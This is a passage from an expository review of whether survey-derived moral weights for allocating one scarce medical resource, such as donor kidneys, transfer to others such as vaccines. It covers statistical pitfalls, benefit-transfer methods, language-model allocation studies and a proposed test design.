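They simulated five years of daily matching 20 times with and without the scores. Both versions matched about 61.7% of patients. The standard version matched all eight types about equally often, while the version with scores matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular. The difference was mainly among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

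Freedman and colleagues got almost the same matches when they replaced the exact scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 to 0.993 in the same order. Breaking ties therefore requires less transfer than a points system does, since only the order of the eight patients has to carry over. But a modest change in one weight can alter that order. The 30-year-old heavy drinker ranks above the 70-year-old who rarely drinks because age counts slightly more than drinking, and they would change places if age counted a sixth less for another resource.

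Freedman and colleagues warned against using their weights directly, even in a real kidney exchange. Real patients are not all 30 or 70 years old, and online workers may not represent the public. Whoever sets the priorities should also be able to ask experts for relevant facts, such as the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission. The respondents had to guess that prognosis, so the weight of −1.23 combines their values with their medical beliefs.

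### How consistent people can produce a weight with the wrong sign

Suppose a candidate's value to a respondent depends on expected benefit and age:

value = β × benefit + γ × age

Benefit is the number of percentage points by which the resource raises the candidate's chance of survival. The weight β says how much a point of benefit counts, and γ says how much a year of age counts in itself, perhaps because older people have already had more life. Suppose also that benefit changes by an average of ρ points with each extra year of age. If an analyst leaves benefit out of the model, the weight on age will be about

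fitted weight = γ + β × ρ

This is omitted variable bias. The formula is exact for a linear regression but approximate for a logit model, where the remaining variation in benefit acts as extra noise and shrinks the weights. Only γ and β describe the respondents' values. Because ρ describes the resource, an analyst who applies the fitted weight to another resource is still using the first resource's ρ.

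The table shows an invented example in which people apply the same values (β = 0.06 and γ = −0.01) to ventilators and vaccines. A ventilator raises a 35-year-old's chance of survival by 70 points and a 65-year-old's by 55. A vaccine raises the 35-year-old's chance by 2 points and the 65-year-old's by 14, because the older person is in much greater danger.

| | Ventilator | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
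| Change in benefit per year of age (ρ) | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Effect of age through benefit (β × ρ) | −0.030 | +0.024 |
| Effect of age itself (γ) | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Weight in a model that includes only age | −0.040 | +0.014 |
| Share choosing the 35-year-old | 77% | 40% |

The ventilator weight of −0.04 predicts that 77% of people would also give the vaccine to the 35-year-old, but only 40% would. Model transfer fails here even though nobody in the example has changed their values and human transfer is perfect. A larger ventilator survey wouldn't fix this, since it would only estimate the −0.04 more precisely. Testing the model on new ventilator answers wouldn't reveal the problem, since the model would predict those well.

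A reversal in the correlation changes the sign of the weight only if age's effect through benefit outweighs the effect of age itself. If the vaccine's benefit rose by only 0.1 points per year of age, the correct weight would still be negative, at −0.004, and the ventilator model would predict the right candidate but greatly exaggerate the majority.

The same problem could affect the kidney weights. If respondents marked down patients with skin cancer because they expected them to die sooner, the weight could reverse for a vaccine that protects people weakened by illness. If they marked down heavy drinkers because they blamed them, that weight might carry over better, as the penalty for ignoring travel advice did in the Dutch survey by Reeskens and colleagues. The kidney choices alone can't show which reason respondents had.

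### Replacing attributes with reasons

One fix is to give the model the benefit as well as the age. In the example, it would then recover weights of 0.06 for benefit and −0.01 for age from the ventilator answers, and correctly predict 40% when given the vaccine's benefits. Freedman and colleagues similarly argued that a machine learning system needs examples varied enough to learn underlying principles that apply in new settings, rather than surface features that predict judgments only in the training data.

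The repair works only if the source survey separates age from benefit. Suppose benefit always fell by exactly half a point per year of age in the ventilator survey. A model with a weight of 0.08 on benefit and none on age would then fit the answers as well as one with a weight of −0.04 on age and none on benefit. For the vaccine, the first model predicts that 28% would choose the 35-year-old, and the second predicts 77%. Researchers can tell the models apart only if the survey includes some young patients with poor prospects and some old patients with good ones.

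Recoding also can't help if people weigh the reasons differently for the new resource. If the weight on age itself were −0.03 for vaccines, 54% would choose the 35-year-old, but the recoded model would still predict 40%. This would be a failure of human transfer, and we could detect it only by asking people about vaccines.

The analyst may also use facts that differ from what respondents had in mind. Suppose respondents imagined that differences in benefit between ventilator patients were twice as large as they really were. Fitting the model with the true benefits would then double the weight on benefit to 0.12. If the same people judged the vaccine's benefits correctly, the model would predict that 24% would choose the younger candidate, instead of 40%. Stating the benefit in the question avoids this problem better than having an analyst add it afterward.

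Finally, recoding can't supply a weight for a reason that is absent from the source domain, as infection risk is from kidney surveys.

### Moving classifiers of moral language between topics

Computer scientists have tested model transfer more often with text than with scarce resources. *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022) used BERT, an early language model, to identify which of ten moral values, such as care, fairness or betrayal, a tweet expressed. Human annotators had already labeled the 35,108 tweets, which covered seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy.

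People can express the same value in different words depending on the topic. Safety means seat belts and speed limits in discussions of driving, but masks and distancing in discussions of COVID-19. A classifier that has learned to associate safety with seat belts may therefore miss it in a tweet about masks.

Liscio and colleagues treated each of the seven topics in turn as new and used the other six as the source. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

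| Training | Score on the new topic | Score on the six source topics |
|---|---|---|
| Source topics only | 64.8 | 73.4 |
| New topic only | 73.1 | 53.3 |
| Source topics, then new topic | 74.2 | 66.2 |
| No training: label every tweet "nonmoral" | 46.0 | 45.9 |

Some of what BERT learned carried over to new topics, but how much varied by topic. On tweets about the Baltimore protests and on a collection of hate speech, the classifier trained on other topics scored slightly worse than labeling everything "nonmoral". On tweets about Hurricane Sandy, the only natural disaster, it scored 49.2, compared with 65.3 for a classifier trained on hurricane tweets, the largest gap among the seven datasets.

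After training on the source topics, BERT needed only 10% of the new topic's tweets to match a classifier trained from scratch on 90% of them. This further training made it perform worse on the source topics, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For the same reason, an agency that adjusts a kidney model with a few vaccine answers might need to keep the original for kidneys.

*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) pointed out that all seven topics came from Twitter. Changing the source of the text can cause bigger failures. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) found that classifiers trained on Twitter identified only about 4% of the Reddit comments expressing care and 1% to 2% of those expressing authority. Classifiers trained on Reddit did better on Twitter, identifying 21%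 of the tweets about authority in one test. Good transfer from one platform to another is therefore weak evidence of good transfer in the reverse direction.

Later language models made specialized training less important for this task. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 16 datasets, including tweets, news, arguments and descriptions of other societies. They asked GPT-4o-mini to label all the values in a text at once, and it did better than the specialized classifiers on most kinds of text that were new to those classifiers.

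Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 50 or 300 examples of tweets, news and Reddit comments often made it worse on other kinds of text. With 30,000 examples, it usually improved, but the original model still had the best score in 12 of 20 comparisons. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a few examples help, because Liscio and colleagues added examples from the new domain, while Chen and colleagues added examples from the old ones and then tested the model elsewhere.

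Neither result shows that moral weights transfer. Recognizing that a text about vaccines mentions fairness is much easier than predicting how many extra deaths people would accept for a fairer distribution. Chen and colleagues deliberately limited their method to scoring which values are relevant and left moral judgments to people.

### Language models and people's choices about kidneys

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' allocation choices with people's, using the same 28 pairs of patients as Freedman and colleagues. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which newer systems have since overtaken. Every model agreed with people on the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked patients. But people gave more weight to age than to drinking, and many models did the opposite. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time,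 whatever the patients' health or drinking habits.

In another set of 14 choices, which also mentioned dependents, Claude 3.5 Haiku favored patients with fewer dependents, unlike most people. The models' answers also varied much less. They chose the less popular patient between 0.2% and 6% of the time, compared with 17% for people. A model's answers can therefore match the majority on every question and still be far less divided than the public's.

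Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models, continuing their training on 3,960 choices, 30 from each of 132 people. They tested the models on the other ten kidney choices that each person had made. Accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. When a coin toss was also an option, the best model reached 66%, but the tuned models missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people had chosen the coin toss.

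A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, reached 77.6% accuracy on the choices without a coin toss. It learned only from the kidney answers, so the tuned language models' accuracy is not evidence that they had learned broader moral principles. Perfect accuracy was probably impossible, because people often change their own answers to close kidney choices.

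The test used the same people, attributes and resource as the training, so it provides no evidence about transfer to vaccines. No published study appears to have tuned a language model on people's choices about one scarce resource and tested it against people's choices about another. A tuned model might do better than a fixed formula, because its earlier training covers what vaccines do and whom they protect. It might also apply to vaccines the preference for younger patients it learned from the kidney answers.

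#### Training on a theory instead of a survey

Some researchers have tested tuned models on unfamiliar dilemmas, but with a different aim. *MoralReason* (2025) trained models to follow a particular ethical theory by rewarding answers that fit it. On dilemmas unlike those in the training data, agreement scores rose from 0.21 to 0.96 for utilitarianism and from 0.21 to 0.66 for deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties. *Geometry of Values* (2026) similarly found that small models could learn to put one value before another, such as honesty before justice, and apply that priority to dilemmas outside the training set.

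These results make it more plausible that a model can apply a reason to a new situation. But a theory or a fixed priority determines the right answer to a new dilemma in advance, whereas survey respondents may combine several reasons and make different tradeoffs for different resources. A model could therefore apply utilitarianism perfectly to vaccines and still mispredict what people would choose.

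### Do language models have stable weights to transfer?

Reusing a language model's moral weights in a new domain makes sense only if its answers are consistent in the source domain. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested this with conflicts between all 21 pairs of seven moral principles, each at six levels of severity. Only GPT-5.2 came close to a consistent ranking, though not in every set of questions. If a model's choices fit no stable ranking, a single list of weights can't describe them even in the source domain.

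In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for contradictions in models' answers when the wording of a moral problem changed. They gave three small open models four problems, two of which involved scarce resources: how to divide a library budget between busy and small branches, and whether a hospital should fund palliative care for ten dying children or screening that would save 50 adults a year. For each problem, they wrote three prompts in the style of each of three ethical theories, translated the answers into logical statements and compared them in pairs.

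They reported contradiction rates of up to 78%, but that figure comes from nine pairs of answers to duty-based questions about lying to a mother with dementia. The contradictions in their tables add up to 19 out of 108 pairs, or about 18%. The library problem produced 1 contradiction in 27 pairs, and the hospital problem produced 6.

Even 18% may be too high, because the two prompts differed in more than wording and asked about opposite actions. One said that lying to the mother violated a duty to tell the truth and asked whether lying was morally correct. The other said that telling her the truth put a rule above protecting her and asked whether telling the truth was morally correct. The researchers also counted some answers as contradictory because they stressed different considerations, which is a weaker inconsistency than recommending opposite actions.

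### The same question about kidneys, lung cancer and hips

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) is the closest test of language models across medical resources. It covers 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 versions in total. In each story, two patients need the same treatment. Patient A has no history of harmful behavior, while patient B has behaved in a way that may have contributed to the illness, such as smoking or drinking heavily.

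For kidneys, the researchers compared the models with people from an earlier study. Both rated patient B's responsibility for the behavior at about 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to patient A, compared with 9.4% of answers from models with extended reasoning and 24.7% from those without it. In most of their other answers, the models chose to decide at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, models rated the unfairness of allocation based on the behavior at 5.6, compared with 3.9 for people.

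A value model that assumed blame always lowers priority would have described most people reasonably well but misjudged these language models. Models without extended reasoning chose patient A in 37.4% of answers when patient B had known the risks, but in only 12.6% when patient B had neither known them nor had easy access to the information. The same change had only a weak effect on people's allocations.

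The models' frequent choice of chance seems to conflict with the results of Dickerson and colleagues, whose models rarely tossed a coin. Hosseini and colleagues tried different wordings, including "flip a coin", but the models still preferred chance. They attributed the difference to the patients, who in their stories were medically alike apart from behavior that the models considered an unfair basis for choosing. Patients in the earlier study could also differ in age or dependents. Models can therefore appear decisive or indecisive about the same resource, depending on which patient attributes a researcher includes.

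To compare resources, Hosseini and colleagues used smoking in all three stories. On average, the models favored patient A in 16% of answers for kidneys, 12% for lung cancer treatment and 23% for hip replacements. The rise for hips was not statistically significant across models. In the hip story, smoking complicated recovery from surgery but had not caused the disease, and the models accordingly held patient B much less responsible for the illness. Smoking was thus less of a reason to blame the patient in that story, but more of a reason to worry about the result of treatment.

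The averages hide large changes in two models, both run without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku always chose at random for kidneys and lung cancer but chose patient A in 85% of its answers about hips. DeepSeek-v4-Pro went from 33% to 73%. An agency that checked either model only on kidneys would have had little warning of its answers about hips.

Hosseini and colleagues had no human answers to these questions for lung cancer or hips, so their comparison shows how consistent the models' answers are across resources, not whether they predict what people would choose. A model that recommends deciding by chance for every resource is perfectly consistent, but its answer doesn't match the choice of the two-thirds of people who would give the kidney to patient A.

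## How should transfer be tested?

Environmental economists have reused survey results for decades and have measured how often this goes wrong. A government considering a river cleanup may want to know what the improvement is worth to people nearby. Surveys express this as willingness to pay, the most money people would give up to get the improvement. A new survey is expensive, so analysts often borrow a figure from a survey about another river, a practice economists call benefit transfer.

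### How large the errors are

To test a borrowed figure, researchers run a new survey at the second river anyway and compare the two results:

transfer error = |predicted − measured| / measured

Transfer can be tested by comparing a value borrowed from one setting with a value measured directly in the new one. If the borrowed value is $130 per household and a new survey gives $100, the error is 30%. Kaul, Boyle and colleagues (2013), in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, collected 1,071 such errors from 31 studies and found a median of 39%. Ready, Navrud and colleagues, in *Benefit transfer in Europe*, surveyed people in five countries about what they would pay to avoid episodes of ill health. Using one country's values in another gave an average error of 38%. These transfers were between places, for the same kind of good. Applying a moral weight from kidney allocation to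 vaccine allocation changes the good itself, so there is little reason to expect smaller errors.

Analysts can also borrow an equation instead of a single figure. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide for governments, gives an example in which willingness to pay equals 3 + 0.5 × income − 0.3 × age + 2.2 × education. If people at the new site are ten years older but otherwise alike, predicted willingness to pay falls by 3. Kaul and colleagues found that borrowed equations were more accurate than borrowed figures, and that combining several studies tended to reduce the error. But an equation corrects only for the differences it includes. Ready and colleagues could not explain the gaps between countries with any respondent characteristic they had measured.

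The same calculation works for moral weights. In the Dutch survey by Reeskens and colleagues, using intensive care weights to predict vaccine weights gives a transfer error of 5% for being unemployed rather than a nurse, 11% for ignoring travel advice and 48% for obesity. Predicting in the opposite direction gives an error of 32% for obesity.

Percentage errors are not useful when a weight is close to zero or changes sign. In the invented example of ventilators and vaccines, a model with only age had an age weight of −0.040 for ventilators, while the correct weight for vaccines was +0.014. The error is 0.054 / 0.014, or 386%. If the correct vaccine weight had been +0.001, the error would have been 4,100%, even though the model would have made much the same mistakes. A test of moral weights therefore also needs to count the choices a model gets wrong and measure how much those mistakes matter.

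The acceptable error depends on the decision. According to the OECD, a rough figure may be enough for an initial screening of policies, but a court setting compensation for pollution needs a more accurate one. Similarly, a health ministry could use borrowed weights to choose questions for a public meeting, but still refuse to base a points system on them.

### Finding no difference is not finding a match

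Researchers have often tested benefit transfer by checking whether the borrowed and measured values differ significantly, and called the transfer valid if they don't. Kristofersson and Navrud (2005), in *Validity Tests of Benefit Transfer*, pointed out that this test favors imprecise surveys. In their example, the measured value is $100 per household and the borrowed value is $110. Whether the $10 gap is statistically significant depends on its standard error, which indicates how much the gap would typically vary between pairs of surveys.

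| Standard error of the gap | Significant difference at the 5% level? | 90% confidence interval for the gap | Equivalent within $20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Yes | $3 to $17 | Yes |
| $8 | No | −$3 to $23 | No |

With the usual test, the more precise surveys count against the transfer and the less precise ones count in its favor. An equivalence test avoids this by starting from the assumption that the values differ by at least some margin Δ, here $20. Researchers can reject that assumption only if

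(gap + Δ) / standard error and (Δ − gap) / standard error

are both above about 1.645, for a test at the 5% level with large samples. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. Here the smaller of the two numbers is 10 / 4 = 2.5 for the precise surveys and 10 / 8 = 1.25 for the imprecise ones.

Kristofersson and Navrud applied the equivalence test to a published study in which two samples valued Dutch meadowland. The average values were 54.5 and 74.2, a gap of 27%, but the study had judged the transfer valid because the gap was not statistically significant. The values failed the equivalence test even with a margin of 50%, and Kristofersson and Navrud concluded that they must be different. That conclusion goes too far, because failing to show equivalence doesn't prove a difference. One sample had only 56 people, and the standard error of the gap was about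 12.7, so the surveys were too imprecise to establish either equivalence or a difference.

The Dutch weights on obesity (−7.4 for intensive care and −5.0 for vaccines) show how much stricter an equivalence test is than a test for a difference. The 2.4-point gap between them is well within sampling error, but a 20% margin around −5.0 allows a gap of only 1 point, so they can't pass. For ignoring travel advice, the gap is 3.0 points and the margin would be 5.7, so those weights would pass if the standard error of the gap were below about 1.6 points.

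The 20% margin is a convention from drug testing, where researchers use it to decide whether two medicines are interchangeable, and it has no justification for moral weights. Researchers should base the margin on the intended use and publish it before they see the answers, because almost any result can pass if they choose the margin afterward.

### Separating weights from noise

Even a precise comparison of weights can mislead, because a logit model can't separate how much people care about an attribute from how consistently they answer. Written out in full, the model is

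P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ × β·(xA − xB)))

Here β is the list of underlying weights, and μ is the scale, which rises as people's choices become less random. Researchers can estimate only the product of μ and β from the answers. Suppose a kidney survey gives weights of −0.04 for a year of age and +0.06 for a point of survival chance, and a ventilator survey gives −0.02 and +0.03. People may care half as much about both attributes when they allocate ventilators, or their answers may be twice as noisy. Both explanations fit the choices equally well.

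In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test for this problem. The analyst fits a separate model to each survey, then a joint model in which both surveys have the same weights but may have different scales. If the joint model fits much worse, the surveys differ by more than noise.

For example, suppose each survey has five attributes. The separate models have a total log-likelihood of −2,500.0, and the joint model has −2,503.1, where values closer to zero mean a better fit. The test statistic is twice the difference, or 6.2. The separate models have ten weights, while the joint model has five weights and one number for the relative scale, so the test has four degrees of freedom. The statistic is below 9.5, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so a difference in noise could explain the results. The analyst can then force the scales to be equal as well. If the log-likelihood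 falls to −2,515.0, the new statistic is 23.8, far above the threshold of 3.8 for one degree of freedom, and the noise levels clearly differ.

The Swait–Louviere test has the weakness that Kristofersson and Navrud described. A small survey will usually pass, because it has too few responses to detect a difference reliably. The test also needs an adjustment if the same people answered both surveys, since their answers are not independent.

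Comparing ratios is simpler because the scale cancels out. An equivalence test can then use a margin that people understand, such as 12 to 18 years of age for ten points of survival. But ratios become very unstable when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. Also, if people really care less about survival when they allocate ventilators, every ratio with survival in the denominator will change, even if they care about everything else as much as before.

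Noise can also create a false correlation between individuals' weights. People who answer carefully tend to have larger weights on every attribute, for both resources, than people who answer almost at random. Raw kidney and vaccine weights can therefore correlate across people even when their values for the two resources are unrelated. Person-level comparisons should use ratios of weights, or models that estimate each person's scale separately.

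### What has to stay the same

Before comparing answers about two resources, researchers need evidence that the questions measure the same thing for both, which psychologists call *measurement invariance*. Suppose people rate three statements meant to measure concern for urgent cases, once for kidneys and once for vaccines. At the weakest level of invariance, the three ratings tend to rise and fall together for both resources. At the next level, a given increase in concern raises each statement's rating as much for kidneys as for vaccines, so researchers can compare how concern relates to other variables. To compare average concern, they also need people with the same level of concern to give each statement the same rating for both resources.

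The Swiss survey's waiting list rule probably fails the last requirement, because its meaning changed between kidneys and hospital beds. Choice experiments need invariance too, so "ten points more likely to survive" has to mean the same thing to respondents for a transplant as for a vaccine.

Even when the questions are comparable, researchers need a reason to believe that a result will hold in a new setting. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out conditions for this, which they called *transportability*. They imagined a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the doctors can calculate

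effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers in that group)

Suppose the treatment helps 20% of younger people and 40% of older people. In Los Angeles, where half the people are older, it helps 30%. If three-quarters of New Yorkers are older, it will help 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40% = 35% of them.

The calculation can go wrong if the researchers recorded something that is only correlated with age. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, the researchers recorded language skills, which don't affect how people respond to the treatment. The Los Angeles average applies unchanged if New Yorkers have different skills only because they learn languages at a younger age, but not if they have different skills because they are older. Data on skills can't distinguish these cases, so the researchers have to know why skills differ between the cities.

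A weight on obesity is ambiguous in the same way as an effect for language skills, because obesity may stand for medical benefit, blame or both. Pearl and Bareinboim's method is to draw a causal diagram and mark every place where the two settings might differ. For kidneys and vaccines, one mark would go on the link between obesity and medical benefit, and medical data on vaccines can correct for that difference. If people also trade benefit against blame differently for vaccines, the judgment itself needs a mark, and the vaccine tradeoff can't be inferred from kidney answers.

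#### Few resources, many differences

Studying several source resources has limited benefit. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) examined trials of small loans in seven countries, predicting each country's result from the other six. Interest rates and other loan conditions differed between countries. The analysis for Bosnia used nine country-level terms, but the other six countries provide only five independent comparisons, so at least four combinations of those terms' effects remain unknown, however many households each trial includes.

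Boyarsky and colleagues therefore calculated a range of possible results under stated limits. In a simplified version of their example, applied to scarce resources, some weight is 1.2 units higher for vaccines than for kidneys. Kidneys treat existing illness and can't be divided, while a supply of vaccine prevents illness and can be divided. These two differences together account for the 1.2 units, but nobody knows how much each contributes. An agency wants the weight for an antiviral drug, which treats illness and can be divided. If each feature can change the weight by at most 1 unit, divisibility adds between 0.2 and 1 unit to the kidney weight. More interviews about kidneys and vaccines would not narrow that range much, but a survey about another divisible treatment might. If the agency had assumed a limit below 0.6, the two effects could not have added up to 1.2, and it would have known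 that its assumption was wrong.

### A study of four resources

A good test of transfer could cover donor kidneys, ventilators, vaccines and places in heated shelters after a winter earthquake. The same 1,000 people would judge all four. Every question would describe two candidates by age, how much the resource raises their chance of survival, whether they are to blame for their need, and how many children depend on them. The wording and levels would be identical for every resource and plausible for all of them, so the survival benefit might range only from 2 to 20 percentage points. Benefit would vary independently of age.

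Half the questions would state the benefit and half would leave it out, to test whether people's values changed or a model based on surface attributes failed.

Each person would complete one session a week, answering 40 questions about one resource, with the resources in random order. Each later session would also repeat ten questions from the previous week, and a short fifth session would repeat ten from the fourth. The repeats would measure how much people's answers to the same questions ordinarily change in a week, which is also the time between one resource and the next. A separate analysis would use only the first sessions to compare people who had not yet seen any other resource. If it showed larger differences between resources than the full data did, people were probably adjusting their later answers to look consistent.

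The researchers would hold out the answers about one resource, say vaccines, and look at them only after publishing their predictions, scoring method and margin.

Holding out a whole resource matters because the model that does best on familiar questions may not do best on new ones. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared models that predict the sure payment people consider as good as a gamble. Flexible machine learning algorithms beat standard economic models on data from the domain they were trained on, but the economic models did better on data from other domains. An analyst who compares a neural network and a short formula on more kidney questions could therefore choose the wrong one for predicting judgments about vaccines.

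#### Four ways to predict the vaccine answers

The study would compare four predictors:

- the source weights unchanged, from a model of the surface attributes
- the source weights with recoded reasons, where the model uses the vaccine's actual benefit for each candidate
- a small target sample, meaning weights fitted only to the vaccine answers of 100 people, whom the researchers then leave out of the test
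- both combined, which starts from the recoded source weights and corrects them with the small sample

The most important comparison is between the borrowed weights and a small sample from the new domain. If interviews with 100 people predict the judgments of the other 900 better than the borrowed weights do, there is little reason to use them.

A simple way to combine two estimates of a weight is to average them according to their precision. The small sample's estimate counts in proportion to 1 / s² and the source estimate in proportion to 1 / (s² + τ²), where s is each estimate's own standard error and τ is the typical difference in the weight between resources. A very large kidney survey can bring the source estimate's s close to zero, but it doesn't reduce τ. The analyst can estimate τ from the three source resources, though only roughly. Both estimates must first be on the same scale,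 which the joint model from the Swait–Louviere test can provide.

#### Three ways to score the predictions

The most obvious score is the percentage of choices a model predicts correctly. If people give the same answer to a repeated question 80% of the time, even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would be right at most about 89% of the time.

Person-level rank shows whether the model's predictions distinguish between people. The researchers would rank people by their predicted and actual rates of choosing the younger candidate, then correlate the two rankings. Unreliable answers limit this correlation too, so interpreting it requires the repeated questions.

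Neither score shows whether the mistakes matter. Picking the wrong person from two nearly equal candidates is less serious than passing over someone with a much stronger claim. The moral cost of an allocation measures this in points of survival:

cost = (value of the better candidate − value of the candidate the model picks) / weight on one point of survival

The values and the weight come from the full set of vaccine answers, so the loss is zero whenever the model picks the candidate that the public's weights favor. The loss reflects the public's own standards, which may be unfair. The researchers should also report it separately for decisions that an older, disabled or poorer candidate should have won, because a low average can hide repeated mistakes against one group.

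### From invented data to a decision

Suppose the study produces the weights below, all on a common scale. The last column applies them to the two vaccine candidates from the earlier invented example, a 35-year-old who would gain 2 points of survival and a 65-year-old who would gain 14.

| Model | Weight on a point of benefit | Weight on a year of age | Share choosing the 35-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
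| Source weights | Not included | −0.040 | 77% |
| Recoded source weights | 0.060 | −0.010 | 40% |
| Small vaccine sample | 0.050 | −0.020 | 50% |
| Both combined | 0.057 | −0.013 | 43% |
| Full vaccine data | 0.060 | −0.012 | 41% |

For the weight on age, the source estimate has a standard error of 0.001, τ is 0.004, and the small sample's estimate has a standard error of 0.006. The source estimate therefore gets about 68% of the weight in the average, so the average is 0.68 × (−0.010) + 0.32 × (−0.020), or about −0.013.

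Based on the full vaccine data, the 65-year-old scores 0.060 × 12 = 0.72 higher for her larger benefit and 0.012 × 30 = 0.36 lower for her age, so she leads by 0.36. With the source weights unchanged, the 35-year-old ranks first instead. The public would consider that mistake as bad as lowering the recipient's chance of survival by 0.36 / 0.060 = 6 points.

The researchers repeat this calculation for every pair of candidates. Before the study, a health ministry had decided that it could accept an average loss of at most 1 point per decision. It would reuse the source weights unchanged if the whole confidence interval for their loss was below 1. Otherwise, it would use adjusted weights, either recoded or combined, if one of those sets passed the same test. If neither passed, it would elicit new weights with a full vaccine survey. Testing three sets of weights raises the risk of wrongly approving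 one, so the ministry uses 97% intervals instead of 90% to keep the overall risk at about 5%.

| Model | Correct choices | Person-level rank correlation | Average moral cost in points (97% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source weights | 57% | 0.31 | 2.6 (2.2–3.0) |
| Recoded source weights | 68% | 0.42 | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) |
| Small vaccine sample | 65% | None | 1.3 (0.7–1.9) |
| Both combined | 69% | 0.42 | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) |

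The decision is to adjust the weights, because the unchanged weights clearly fail and the recoded weights pass without any vaccine interviews. Combining the recoded weights with the small sample is slightly better, so the ministry could start with the recoded weights and correct them after interviewing 100 people. The small sample alone may or may not be good enough, since its interval includes 1.

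A company that wanted software to stand in for individual patients should reach a different decision from the same results. The small sample gives everyone identical weights, so it can't rank people, and applying its correction equally to everyone doesn't change their order. If the company had required a correlation of at least 0.6, it would have to ask each patient about vaccines, because the best model reaches only 0.42.

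Success with vaccines would not show that the same weights work for dialysis machines. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes how Andrews and colleagues train a model on one randomly drawn domain and test it on another. Their guarantees about future errors depend on the domains being drawn at random. Even if someone tested a fixed model on four randomly drawn resources, the model would have a one-in-five chance of making a larger error on a fifth than on any of the four. Researchers choose resources because they are important or in the news, so the real risk could be higher.

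### How close existing studies come

None of the surveys described does all of this across organs, ventilators, vaccines and aid. The Dutch survey by Reeskens and colleagues comes closest, but it covers two resources and reports only averages. The Swiss survey did not measure tradeoffs, and Hannan and colleagues had different people judge each resource. The studies that repeated questions across sessions asked only about kidneys.

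Health researchers have begun to consider benefit transfer for studies of patient preferences. In *Do We Always Need a New Preference Study?*, Bui, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues reviewed 777 studies of how patients weigh the risks and benefits of treatments, including 580 choice experiments. They judged that reuse seemed feasible for type 2 diabetes, where 46 choice experiments had fairly similar attributes and reported their results consistently. For most other conditions, the studies were too scattered to compare. They assessed whether the studies were suitable for transfer but did not measure transfer errors between resources. The patients were also choosing treatments for themselves rather than deciding who should go without treatment.

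Surveys about scarce resources have much less in common than the diabetes studies do, and two surveys that share only age have no tradeoff ratio to compare. If future surveys of any scarce resource all included age, stated benefit and one measure of blame, with the same wording and levels, researchers could begin to measure transfer errors without running the full study.
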